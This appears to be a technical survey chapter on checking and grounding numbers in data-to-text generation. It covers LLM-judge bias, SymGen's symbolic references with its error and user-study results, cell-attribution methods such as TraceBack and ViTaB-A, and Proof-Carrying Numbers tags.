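The first precaution is to score some texts by hand and keep them from anyone who is adjusting the prompt. Without its held-out sample, the Czech team would have measured DeepSeek's kappa as 0.555 instead of 0.350. The sample should include many faulty texts, because a judge that gives every text the top score will look accurate if nearly all of them deserve it.

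It also helps to compare several judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a model repeated its own verdict 86% of the time, while different models agreed only 76% of the time. Repeating one judge therefore makes its verdicts look more certain than they are. A repeat run is still useful for measuring random variation. When Kochelka and colleagues ran DeepSeek twice with the same prompt, 11% of its scores changed. Disclosing the type of input changed 24%, so they could tell that the effect was more than noise.

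Finally, a developer comparing two report-writing systems has to measure the judge's bias separately for each. To do this, they subtract the human score from the judge's score for each hand-scored text, then average these differences for each system. If the judge scores one system 0.3 points too high and the other 0.1 points too high, its bias shifts the comparison by 0.2 points in favour of the first. The same check works for languages, input lengths or any other grouping. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends also grouping texts by how much people agree about them, and comparing the judge with an individual person within each group, because a single pooled human score can mislead.

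Detecting a small bias in a judge takes many hand-scored texts. If the differences between the judge's scores and the human's have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 108 texts split into two equal groups give a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 0.8 × √(2/54) ≈ 0.3 points. Narrowing the margin to 0.05, about the size of the penalty Kimi reported, would take nearly 2,000 texts per group. With a few hundred hand-scored texts, a developer can trust a judge on large differences between systems but not on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

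### How faithful large models are on simple inputs

The biases matter less for broad comparisons, on which Kimi and DeepSeek agree. When writing in English from a few triples, the two largest open-weight models in the study, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.97 out of 5 with Kimi as the judge and 4.89 with DeepSeek. The three smallest models averaged 4.70 with Kimi and 4.63 with DeepSeek. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, Kimi gave the large models an average of 4.85 and the small ones 1.43, often because the small models did not write in the language at all.

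Inputs this short leave the model little to select or calculate, so such scores don't carry over to longer reports. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, Song and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 errors when GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, described an entity from a short list of facts, and 0.76 when it summarised a five-day weather forecast from thousands of tokens of data.

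## How SymGen generates text with references into the data

Every checker described so far receives a finished text and has to work out which part of the data each number came from. A program that fills in a template can record the field behind each number. SymGen, short for "symbolically grounded generation", keeps this advantage but has a language model write a new template for each record.

### Templates written by people and by models

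A hand-written template for game reports might include the sentence "[winner] beat [loser] [winner's points]–[loser's points]", with a rule that finds the winner by comparing the final scores. For the game in Phoenix, the program would print "Memphis beat Phoenix 102–91". The rule makes the word "beat" as reliable as the numbers, because the program uses it only for the team with more points.

The template system that Wiseman and colleagues tested got nearly all its facts right, despite its low BLEU score. *Incorporating Consistency Verification into Neural Data-to-Document Generation* (2018) attributes this accuracy to the rules that insert the data directly into the placeholders.

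But templates are rigid. According to *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (2021), template reports cover a fixed number of high-scoring players and can't merge related facts into one sentence. Each sentence is fluent, but the whole report sounds stilted. Land of Basketball's *Game Stats* shows that in the Phoenix game, P.J. Tucker of the Suns took 11 rebounds, more than anyone else, but scored only five points. A template about the leading scorers would leave him out. A programmer could add a rule for rebounds, but every rule takes work, and few carry over to another subject. The 2021 paper's template system did worse on baseball than on basketball, for which a good template is easier to write.

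A language model can write the text-generating program in place of a human programmer. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, had a model write one Python program for a whole collection of records. The program's texts were closer to the human-written references than texts the same model wrote directly, and they contained fewer hallucinations than those of a fine-tuned BART model. The program also runs on a single ordinary processor. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, which uses several agents to build such a program, cautions that the program can still produce false statements and needs thorough testing before use. Developers can test it in advance because it stays the same for every record. SymGen's template can suit each game, but nobody can test it before the record arrives.

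### Writing field names instead of values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues introduced SymGen in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023) and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. *Generating Data for Symbolic Language with Large Language Models*, by Ye, Li and colleagues, describes an unrelated method, also called SymGen, that produces training data for tasks such as writing code.

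The definition treats a data record as a set of pairs, each a field name and its value:

*d* = {(*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}.

Let *V* be the model's vocabulary and *F* the set of field names. An ordinary response *y* is a sequence of words from *V*. A symbolic response *ỹ* can also contain field names, so *ỹ* ∈ (*V* ∪ *F*)∗, where the star means sequences of any length. Rendering replaces each field name *f*ⱼ in *ỹ* with its value *v*ⱼ and leaves the words unchanged.

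The record of the Phoenix game could look like this in JSON:

```
{
  "visitor": {
    "name": "Memphis Grizzlies",
    "halftime": 46, "final": 102, "wins": 5, "losses": 0,
    "players": {
      "conley": {"name": "Mike Conley", "points": 24},
      "gasol": {"name": "Marc Gasol", "points": 18}
    }
  },
  "home": {
    "name": "Phoenix Suns",
    "halftime": 52, "final": 91, "wins": 3, "losses": 2,
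    "players": {
      "thomas": {"name": "Isaiah Thomas", "points": 15}
    }
  }
}
```

SymGen uses the notation of Jinja, a template language for Python in which double curly brackets mark the parts to fill in. A model might write:

```
The {{ visitor.name }} ({{ visitor.wins }}-{{ visitor.losses }}) beat
the {{ home.name }} {{ visitor.final }}-{{ home.final }}. They trailed
{{ home.halftime }}-{{ visitor.halftime }} at half-time but scored
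{{ visitor.final - visitor.halftime }} points after it.
{{ visitor.players.conley.name }} led them with
{{ visitor.players.conley.points }} points.
```

After rendering, the text is:

> The Memphis Grizzlies (5-0) beat the Phoenix Suns 102-91. They trailed 52-46 at half-time but scored 56 points in the second half. Mike Conley led them with 24 points.

The model never writes the digits of the score, so it can't mistype them. Even if it would otherwise have written that Conley scored 42, the text would still give 24, the value in the data.

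Exact copying also preserves errors in the data. One SynthBio record, about an invented German philosopher, has "Germany" in its language field. GPT-4 first wrote in ordinary prose that he "wrote in German". When it rewrote the sentence with a reference to the field, the sentence rendered as "He wrote in Germany".

### References that calculate

The formal definition covers only single fields, but Jinja can also evaluate expressions. In the example, the renderer computes 102 − 46 = 56. Real basketball records often list points per quarter instead of a half-time score. Land of Basketball lists 26, 20, 30 and 26 for Memphis, so a model using those fields would add the first two for the half-time score (46) and the last two for the points after the break (56). Jinja can also extract part of a value. The expression `visitor.players.conley.name.split(' ')[1]` selects the second word of "Mike Conley",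 which is useful when a report has already given his full name.

The renderer does the arithmetic correctly, but the model can still choose the wrong formula. If the model wrote `visitor.final - home.halftime`, the renderer would correctly compute 102 − 52 and print 50, which is not the number of points Memphis scored after half-time. A wrong database query causes the same kind of error. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found real cases, including one in which the model added 1 to values for no good reason. A reader who sees the "+1" can at least tell where the wrong number came from.

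### What the reader sees

The display highlights the parts of the text that came from references. When a reader moves the cursor over one, a small label describes the field, and the corresponding entry lights up in the table beside the text. For the Phoenix report, it could work like this:

| Words in the report | What the model wrote | What the reader can look up |
|---|---|---|
| "24" | A reference to Conley's points | "Mike Conley, points", with the 24 marked in the table |
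| "56" | Final points minus half-time points | Both fields, with the values 102 and 46 |
| "led them with" | The same words | Nothing |

MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses* describes the plain parts as showing users which phrases need more attention. In this report, the reader still has to check "beat", "trailed", "at half-time" and "led them". A rule in the hand-written template would have covered "beat", but in SymGen the word is connecting prose, and the model could have written "lost to" in front of the same correct score.

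### The prompt

Torroba Hennigen and his co-authors prompt the model with the record, the task and a small example of a reference. If the place of birth in the record is "Ohio", the model should write `{{ data.place_of_birth }}` instead of the word. They instruct the model to use references whenever possible and to refer only to fields that exist. Such prompts work without special training, probably because the models were trained on many templates of this kind from the web.

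SymGen worked poorly when most of the data sat in numbered lists, where a reference might be `box_scores[1][5]`. The researchers therefore reorganised the basketball records so that a reference contains the player's name, as in `box_score.shabazz_napier.fgm`. They suggest that writing the name helps the model find the right statistic, much as writing out intermediate steps helps with a calculation.

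The model doesn't have to use references, though. The demonstration for basketball reports is a human-written article that the researchers converted to use references, but it still has "a seven-point win" in plain text, even though an expression could have computed the seven from the final scores, 99 and 92. Saturday night, the name of the arena and a player's injured hamstring also appear in plain text. A model that imitates this demonstration may learn to add unsupported details along with the references, as LLaDA seems to have done when describing Wikipedia tables.

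### Direct and indirect generation

In the *direct* variant, the model writes the symbolic response in one step. In the *indirect* variant, it first writes an ordinary report and then rewrites it with references. The indirect variant should keep the quality of ordinary text if inserting references is no harder than writing the report.

The second step can also correct mistakes. Suppose the first draft gives Conley 42 points, but the data has 24. If the model replaces the 42 with a reference to his points, the final text shows 24. If it leaves the 42 as plain digits, the error stays, but without a highlight.

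Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that the indirect variant needs roughly twice as many generated tokens, which raises the price when a provider charges by the token. References are also longer than the values they replace. The symbolic version of the Phoenix report has about 355 characters and the rendered version 157, so even direct generation produces more than twice as much text as ordinary prompting does. The indirect variant would produce both versions, or about 510 characters.

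The researchers used the indirect variant only with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 often began with references instead of first writing an ordinary draft as instructed, even when given demonstrations.

### When a reference fails

A reference can point to a field that doesn't exist. The small record of the Phoenix game doesn't include assists, so "Conley had {{ visitor.players.conley.assists }} assists" would become "Conley had undefined assists". This is a *local* error, because the rest of the report still appears. It looks bad but is easy to notice. A model writing ordinary text might instead have given a number that the record doesn't support, either by inventing one or by supplying the true one, 11, from memory.

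A *global* error occurs when the renderer can't process the response at all. SymGen then replaces the entire text with "The text is not available." In tests on company data, most faulty references involved the field `50DayMovingAverage`. Jinja requires brackets and quotation marks around a field name that starts with a digit, so the renderer can't process the response if the model uses ordinary dot notation.

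The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one failed reference. SynthBio contains biographies of invented people. RotoWire is Wiseman and colleagues' collection of basketball reports, with more than 600 data points per game. The obituaries are for famous scientists. The demonstrations were two worked examples for the biographies and obituaries and one for basketball.

| Task | Model and variant | No demonstrations | With demonstrations |
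|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio | GPT-3.5, direct | 0.28% | 3.30% |
| SynthBio | GPT-4, direct | 0% | 2.11% |
| SynthBio | GPT-4, indirect | 0% | 3.21% |
| RotoWire | GPT-3.5, direct | 4.00% | 0% |
| RotoWire | GPT-4, direct | 0% | 0% |
| RotoWire | GPT-4, indirect | 0% | 2.00% |
| Obituaries | GPT-3.5, direct | 0% | 1.39% |

Torroba Hennigen and his co-authors write that GPT-3.5 makes more of these errors than GPT-4, that the indirect variant makes more than the direct one, and that demonstrations tend to reduce them. The figures support the first two claims but not the third. With demonstrations, errors became more common in five of the seven rows and less common in only one. This may be because a SynthBio demonstration uses complicated expressions, such as one that splits a list of mountains at the commas and takes the fourth item. A model that copies this pattern for a shorter list gets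 an undefined value.

The researchers suggest restricting the model's output to valid expressions, which would prevent syntax errors. A program can also test whether a response renders before anyone sees it and rerun the model if it doesn't. Neither measure would catch a valid reference to the wrong field, though such references were rare when the researchers checked by hand.

### How close the texts come to human writing

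Having a model write references into its text could make its prose worse. To test this, the researchers compared SymGen with an ordinary prompt to the same model on 364 SynthBio biographies and 100 RotoWire games. The table shows BLEU scores.

| Task and model | Demonstrations | Ordinary prompt | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthBio, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 31.15 | 26.64 | – |
| SynthBio, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 30.98 | 32.43 | – |
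| SynthBio, GPT-4 | 0 | 30.08 | 33.31 | 35.02 |
| SynthBio, GPT-4 | 2 | 32.43 | 36.83 | 37.56 |
| RotoWire, GPT-3.5 | 0 | 5.87 | 5.07 | – |
| RotoWire, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12.26 | 9.10 | – |
| RotoWire, GPT-4 | 0 | 4.94 | 2.24 | 4.66 |
| RotoWire, GPT-4 | 1 | 9.11 | 7.02 | 8.29 |

On the biographies, SymGen did better than the ordinary prompt in every case except GPT-3.5 without demonstrations. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of exact form, was slightly less favourable. With two demonstrations, GPT-3.5's direct variant scored just below the ordinary prompt (53.3 against 54.7), and both of GPT-4's variants scored just above it (57.7 and 57.9 against 56.4).

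On basketball reports, SymGen scored lower than the ordinary prompt in all six comparisons, although GPT-4's indirect variant came close. Rendering errors can't explain most of this gap, because GPT-4's direct variant had none and still scored more than two points lower, both with and without a demonstration. The ordinary prompt also did better with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. Torroba Hennigen and his co-authors therefore suggest having GPT-3.5 write the report and GPT-4 insert the references.

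These scores don't show which reports were more faithful. The researchers also did not have people rate the style of the texts, so the evidence that references don't make the text less fluent is indirect.

### Obituaries with false facts

A second test used records that contradict what a model learned in training. The researchers collected up to 27 facts about each of 167 well-known scientists, such as birthplace, employer and cause of death. They then made altered copies of each record, replacing half or all of the facts except name, age and gender with values from other scientists. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries from the records. To measure factual accuracy, they had GPT-3.5 answer a question about each fact ("Where was X born?") using only the obituary, or reply "Unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer.

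| Prompt | Demonstrations | Correct | Unknown | Correct among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 69.05% | 14.10% | 80.35% |
| Direct SymGen | 0 | 71.83% | 14.60% | 84.07% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 79.34% | 5.53% | 83.95% |
| Direct SymGen | 2 | 78.61% | 6.76% | 84.28% |

Without demonstrations, SymGen's obituaries led to more correct answers. With two demonstrations, they led to slightly fewer, because the share of unanswered questions was 1.23 percentage points higher. The answers given were correct about equally often. With about 21 fields per record, the increase in unanswered questions amounts to roughly one more missing fact for every four obituaries. Failed references probably explain few of the additional unanswered questions, since only 1.39% of the obituaries contained one.

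An answer counted as correct only if it matched the record word for word, so some apparent errors are probably differences in phrasing. The figures also combine true and altered records, so they don't show whether references helped more with the false facts.

Symbolic references should help keep generated text faithful to the data. For example, a reference to the date field would have stopped Llama 4 Scout from changing the date of the Battle of White Mountain from the 2013 given in the data to 1620. This protection may be less necessary now, because Kochelka and colleagues found only a very small penalty for false inputs in newer models. When they also told the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct anything, the average score changed by only 0.012 points on the five-point scale, and 88% of the texts got the same score. Rendering would prevent the remaining substitutions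 wherever the model used a reference, but the model could still write "in 1620" as plain text.

### Comparing values that the model hasn't written out

References caused the most trouble in a test with 32 questions about companies, such as which of two had the larger market value. One of the researchers judged whether each answer was acceptable.

| Model and prompt | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
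|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 21 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 30 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| GPT-4, direct | 28 of 32 | 28 of 32 |
| GPT-4, indirect | 29 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

GPT-4's results differ by only one or two questions, too few to rank the methods. GPT-3.5 did much worse with references. Some of its answers failed to render, but it also had trouble picking the largest of several numbers. The researchers think this is likely because the text it writes with references contains only field names, so it has to look back to the record for every value. In an ordinary answer, a model can first list the values and then compare them in its own text.

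A game report requires the same kind of comparison. To write "Conley led them", the model must compare 24 with 18, but neither number appears in the symbolic text. The indirect variant avoids the problem because the first draft contains the actual values.

The researchers judged these answers leniently. If a question had one right answer, they accepted a response that reached it, even if its explanation contained faulty reasoning or false statements.

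### Arithmetic problems

SymGen can also chain calculations. The researchers tested this on 200 problems each from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and GSM-hard, which replaces one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. These problems come without a data record, so the model creates its own fields. In one demonstration, a grove has 15 trees before planting and 21 afterwards. The model stores both numbers under names and writes `{% set trees_planted = final_trees - initial_trees %}`, which the renderer evaluates as 6.

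The table compares SymGen with two other methods. In *chain of thought*, the model writes its reasoning in words and does the arithmetic itself. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), it writes a program, which a computer then runs.

| Problems and model | Chain of thought | SymGen | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| GSM-hard, GPT-3.5 | 53.5% | 60.5% | 73.0% |
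| GSM-hard, GPT-4 | 64.0% | 75.0% | 79.5% |

On the ordinary problems, where the numbers are small, the methods hardly differed. On GSM-hard, SymGen beat chain of thought by 11 points with GPT-4 and by 7 with GPT-3.5, because software did the arithmetic. PAL did better still, probably because a full programming language can do more than Jinja. GPT-3.5 sometimes set an unknown quantity to "x", as in algebra, but Jinja can't solve equations.

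This supports leaving sums and differences to the renderer in reports based on data, especially when the numbers are large. It doesn't show how often a model chooses the right fields for a calculation, since the problems had no fields to choose from.

### Newer models

All these results come from the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments with newer models. Current models write code far better, so they would probably produce fewer broken references. Reasoning models can also compare values before they start the answer, which should help with questions like those about companies. It is harder to guess whether references would still lower the quality of long reports.

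The closest later test is in *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). In one of the methods it compares, a language model chooses the values for a template's fixed slots, and software then writes them out. The model has less freedom than in SymGen, where it also writes the sentences. When the researchers repeated the process on the same statistics, only 61.1% of the numbers that appeared in either of two reports appeared in both.

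The software rendered every chosen value consistently, so the variation came from the model's choices. In the Phoenix game, one run might report Conley's 24 points and another Gasol's 18. Both reports would be faithful, and a sports editor might accept either. Fan and colleagues argue that a statistical report should not vary this way, because the findings are fixed before the writing starts.

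## Whether the references are correct and help readers check

Rendering guarantees that a number in the text matches the field the model named, but the model may have named the wrong field. This usually makes the number wrong too. If the wrong field holds the same value as the right one, the text is still correct and only the reference is wrong.

### Right number, wrong field

The number 11 appears five times in Land of Basketball's full statistics for the Phoenix game, as Mike Conley's assists, Gerald Green's points, the Suns' steals, and P.J. Tucker's total rebounds and defensive rebounds. Suppose a model writes "Conley had 11 assists" but takes the 11 from Tucker's rebounds. The sentence is true, so a checker that compares it with the data will find nothing wrong. But a reader who moves the cursor over the number will see "P.J. Tucker, rebounds" and will have to look up Conley's assists.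 A reader who trusts the highlight without reading the label will accept the sentence, which does no harm here, but the same habit would let a wrong number through. MIT EECS acknowledges that the model could cite the wrong variable and that the person checking the text might not notice.

A wrong reference can also cause a factual error later. If the league corrected Tucker's rebounds to 12 and a website rendered the report again, the new version would give Conley 12 assists.

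### How often the references were right

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the references in reports on 20 RotoWire games, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They define accuracy for a report with *m* references as

(1/*m*) Σ 1[*f̂*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ],

where *f̂*ⱼ is the field that the model named and *f*ⱼ is the field that the context calls for. The bracketed term counts as 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. Three of the researchers made 9,068 judgements in total and agreed with one another 97.8% of the time.

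For comparison, they also added references with a simple search. For each field in the data, a program looks for the field's value in the text and links every occurrence to that field. In a report on the Phoenix game, it would link Conley's 11 assists to all five fields with that value, although only one is right.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SymGen, direct variant | 99.77% | 99.52% |
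| Search for matching values | 35.40% | 46.10% |

At 99.52% accuracy, reports with 40 references each would have about one wrong reference in every five reports (40 × 0.0048 ≈ 0.19 per report). The judges designed the method themselves, but there is little room for opinion about which field "11 assists" should point to.

The search is a weak baseline because it ignores the words around the number. A rule that also matches names in the sentence, like the Laval team's, would exclude Green and Tucker when the sentence mentions only Conley. The gap of more than 50 percentage points therefore exaggerates SymGen's advantage over better ways of adding references to finished text.

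The accuracy figures cover only the references that the models wrote. They leave out any number that a model typed as plain digits, and they don't measure whether the sentence is true. The researchers also tested only the direct variant. In the indirect variant, the model has to match the numbers in its own draft to fields, so its references could be less accurate.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

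To find out whether references help people check a text, Torroba Hennigen and his co-authors recruited 60 participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. They took five basketball reports that GPT-4 had written with the indirect variant, verified them by hand, and made three faulty versions of each. They created each error by replacing a random reference with one to another field whose value differed by at most two.

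In the Phoenix report, they could have replaced Conley's 24 points with the 23 points of Eric Bledsoe, who played for the Suns. The text would then read "Mike Conley led them with 23 points", and the label on the number would be "Eric Bledsoe, points".

After three practice examples, each participant judged four reports against the game's statistics, two with highlighted references and two without. Each report had a 50% chance of containing an error, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers. The table gives the averages, with confidence and ease rated from 1 to 5.

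| | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| Time per report | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the answer | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding | 4.14 | 3.63 |

References reduced the average time by about 20%, but participants found errors equally often with and without them. In a final survey, 50 of the 60 agreed that the references made the task easier, and 43 agreed that they felt more confident.

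It is surprising that participants didn't find more errors, since the label on a planted error named the wrong field. One practice example even pointed out this clue. In that example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and the label showed that the 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Participants may have compared the numbers with the table and paid little attention to the labels.

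The study was also too small to detect a moderate difference. The 60 participants made 120 judgements with each type of display, but only about 60 of those judgements were of faulty reports. If participants found 80% of the errors without references, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/60) ≈ 14 percentage points. References could therefore have made people somewhat better or somewhat worse at finding errors.

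### The planted errors were all in highlighted numbers

All the errors in this study were in highlighted text, so participants could have found them without checking anything else. That would be a poor strategy for real SymGen output. Almost all the references in the accuracy test were correct, so a reader should look mainly for errors in the connecting prose. In the flawed report that Thomson and Reiter used as an example, these would include "strong", "out-scored", "leading" and "Isaiah Thomas added". The study shows that references help people trace numbers to a table faster, but it doesn't show whether references make people better or worse at noticing errors in the connecting prose.

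This makes the rise in confidence harder to interpret. The rise would be harmless if people had been too unsure before, but their average confidence was already 4.44 out of 5, which suggests they had few doubts. The risk with real reports is that readers who see many correctly sourced numbers will also trust the words between them.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a study of a related method, suggests that this can happen. Models repeated a question with tags around its key facts and then tagged the same facts in the answer, and software displayed the tagged facts as coloured highlights. People judging whether an answer was correct took 47 seconds on average with highlights and 62 without. The highlights made them better at recognising correct answers but also tended to make them accept wrong ones. In a maths problem, every highlighted number can match the question even if the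 model combines the numbers wrongly. "Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points" has the same kind of flaw, since the 18 is correct but the conclusion that he led the team is not.

Links to a source can also help people notice errors. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed people medical notes next to summaries by GPT-4. Moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Each of the twenty participants answered two questions with links and two without, on points where the summary contradicted the note or went beyond it. They answered 28 of 40 correctly with links (70%), compared with 5 of 40 without (12.5%). When the summaries were accurate, the difference was smaller (90% compared with 75%) and could have been due to chance.

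The links probably helped so much more than SymGen's references for two reasons. The questions directed readers to the faulty part of the summary, whereas SymGen's participants had to search a whole report. The links also led to passages that could contradict the summary. A rendered number always agrees with the field it came from, so following the reference reveals an error only if the reader notices that the reference points to the wrong field.

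The participants' preference for references is weaker evidence than their speed. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions about invented company documents, using answers written by GPT-5. The highlights in this study marked doubtful sentences, whereas SymGen's mark the parts with a source. The table shows how many quiz questions people answered correctly with each display.

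| Display | Correct |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours, with explanations | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, but adding explanations didn't measurably improve their answers. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that a survey alone is a poor way to choose between displays.

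### Adding references to finished text

A newsroom with a system that already writes good reports without references could keep it and have another program look for the source of each statement afterwards. Kambhamettu and her co-authors created their links this way, by having GPT-4 split each summary into claims and match each claim to a passage. Doctors who reviewed 159 links judged 129 completely correct (81%), 18 slightly different in meaning and 12 wrong. Many of the wrong links came from errors in the summary, for which no matching passage existed.

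Studies of citations to text documents don't clearly favour either citing while writing or adding citations to a finished draft. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% compared with 75%) but included only 27% of the expected citations, compared with 74% for adding them later. On ALCE, a collection of questions, the most advanced method that added citations later did better on both measures. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

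This result doesn't carry over directly to symbolic references. With an ordinary citation, the model writes both the statement and the marker beside it, and the two may not agree, whereas in SymGen the number is filled in from the field the model names. The methods compared also differed in more than the order of their steps.

With tables, finding the source afterwards is harder because the finished text doesn't show which cells a number came from. A model that writes "{{ q3 + q4 }} points after half-time" has named the cells for the third and fourth quarters. A program that starts from "56 points after half-time" has to work out that the number is a sum and find the two quarters. Memphis's points in the first and third quarters also add up to 56 (26 + 30), so checking the arithmetic would not show that the program had picked the wrong quarters. RotoWire records have an average of 644 fields,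 which can form about 207,000 pairs (644 × 643/2), before counting different operations or calculations with three or more fields. The words "after half-time" rule out most of the wrong pairs if the program interprets them correctly.

Searching afterwards has an advantage too, because it can find evidence for the connecting prose as well as the numbers. For "Memphis beat Phoenix", it could mark the two final scores, even though neither appears in the phrase.

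### TraceBack: which cells support an answer

*TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the cells that support an answer to a question about a table. The goal is to select enough cells to derive the answer, but no unnecessary ones. *Explicit* cells contain values that appear in the answer, while *implicit* cells are needed only to work it out. For example, if someone asks how long an event lasted and the answer is "50 seconds", the start and end times are implicit cells.

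TraceBack uses GPT-4o in five steps:

1. Choose the columns needed to derive the answer, including those it doesn't mention.
2. Write a filter, similar to a database query, that keeps only the relevant rows.
3. Split the question into smaller ones, such as "When did the event start?" and "When did it end?"
4. Find the cells that answer each smaller question.
5. Match these cells to the phrases of the original answer.

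The researchers tested TraceBack on about 1,500 examples from three collections. The ToTTo and FeTaQA examples use Wikipedia tables, and the AIT-QA examples use tables from airlines' annual reports. Annotators marked the supporting cells by hand, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.72), because the existing labels were unreliable. In samples of 500, the researchers found errors in 21.7% of the ToTTo labels and 55.3% of the FeTaQA labels, often because the labels included irrelevant cells.

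Precision and recall compare the selected cells with the hand-marked ones. Suppose a table has a row for each team, and the text states that Memphis scored 56 after half-time. The correct cells are Memphis's final and half-time scores. If a method selects these two cells plus Memphis's wins and Phoenix's final score, its cell precision is 2/4 and its recall is 2/2. Its row precision is 1/2 because it selected two rows and only one was correct. Its column precision is 2/3 because it selected three columns and two were correct.

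Each cell below gives TraceBack's precision, then its recall, in per cent.

| Collection | Rows | Columns | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 71.2 / 80.4 | 91.5 / 77.6 | 74.2 / 67.1 |
| FeTaQA | 94.3 / 93.4 | 96.4 / 83.1 | 89.8 / 78.8 |
| AIT-QA | 96.7 / 97.1 | 54.1 / 98.1 | 52.4 / 95.2 |

Even on FeTaQA, where the results were best overall, about one in ten selected cells was wrong or unnecessary, and the method missed about one in five of the cells it needed. On the airline tables, it found nearly all the cells it needed but selected almost as many wrong cells as right ones.

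Splitting the question raised cell precision from 56.0% to 74.2% on ToTTo and from 65.4% to 89.8% on FeTaQA. Removing rows and columns early was less clearly useful. Without that step, precision on the airline tables in AIT-QA rose from 52.4% to 86.3%, while recall fell by only about two points. A developer would need to test the steps on the kind of table the system will use. Showing GPT-4o a few examples and asking for the cells worked much worse, with a cell precision of 27.4% on FeTaQA and 2.2% on AIT-QA.

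These figures aren't directly comparable with SymGen's 99.5% because TraceBack also has to find implicit cells, while SymGen's accuracy covers only the references the model wrote. SymGen's test has no equivalent of recall, so it doesn't show how many statements lacked a reference.

### ViTaB-A: correct answers without the correct cells

A model may answer a question about a table correctly but fail to identify the cells that support the answer. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately. In the second test, the model received the question and the correct answer, and only had to name the supporting cells by coordinates such as B3. The study used 200 tables in each of three formats: Markdown (a plain-text layout with visible rows and columns), JSON and images.

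The table shows average accuracy for four open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters each, using three kinds of prompt.

| Format | Answering the question | Naming the cells | Naming the rows | Naming the columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 55.1% | 25.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| JSON | 55.2% | 0.9% | 5.9% | 26.2% |
| Image | 48.7% | 33.9% | 61.0% | 44.2% |

In Markdown and images, the models identified rows more reliably than columns. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that this is because a row usually describes one recognisable thing, such as a person or product, while a column holds a more abstract property. In a basketball report, a model might find Conley's row but confuse his assists with his rebounds.

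Larger models did better, except with JSON. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen3-VL 32B named the right cells for 70.1% of the images (F1 0.77) and 59.0% of the Markdown tables (F1 0.69), but only 1.0% of the JSON tables (F1 0.02).

SymGen also uses JSON, yet nearly all its references were correct, most likely because its models write a field's own name, which already contains the player and the statistic. The models in ViTaB-A instead have to convert a place in nested text into a letter and a number. The small models answered questions equally well from JSON and Markdown, which also suggests that coordinates were a large part of the problem. A developer who adds references afterwards should therefore probably ask for field names instead of coordinates.

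The models' confidence did not help identify the wrong references. On Markdown tables, the small models' average confidence in the cells they chose was 74%, based on the probabilities of the words they wrote, but only about 26% of their answers were right. When asked to rate their choices in words, they gave ratings equivalent to 65% on average. If a newsroom displayed only the references to which such a model gave high confidence scores, many would still point to the wrong cells.

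## Verifying numbers at display and fixing claims before writing

SymGen keeps a model from mistyping a value by having software fill it in. Alternatively, the model can type the number and a program can compare it with the data before the reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes this for chatbots that answer questions from official statistics. The paper's main example is economic growth in the Philippines. The official figure for 2024 is 5.7%, but a model could retrieve it and still write 6%.

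### Tags, policies and marks

A PCN system answers a question in four steps:

1. A retriever fetches the relevant figures from a database, each with an identifier.
2. The language model writes an answer and puts each number in a tag with the identifier of its source.
3. A program called the verifier looks up the identifier and compares the two values.
4. The interface displays the answer and marks the numbers that passed.

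Solatorio calls each retrieved figure a *claim*, although it is an entry in the data and not a statement in the text. A claim has seven parts:

*c* = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, *v*₀, *u*, *m*⟩.

Here *v*₀ is the value, *u* its unit and *m* other information, such as the version of the dataset. The Philippine figure is ⟨clm_7ef6, GDP growth, Philippines, 2024, 5.7, %, *m*⟩. The model could use it like this:

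```
The Philippine economy grew by <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2024.
```

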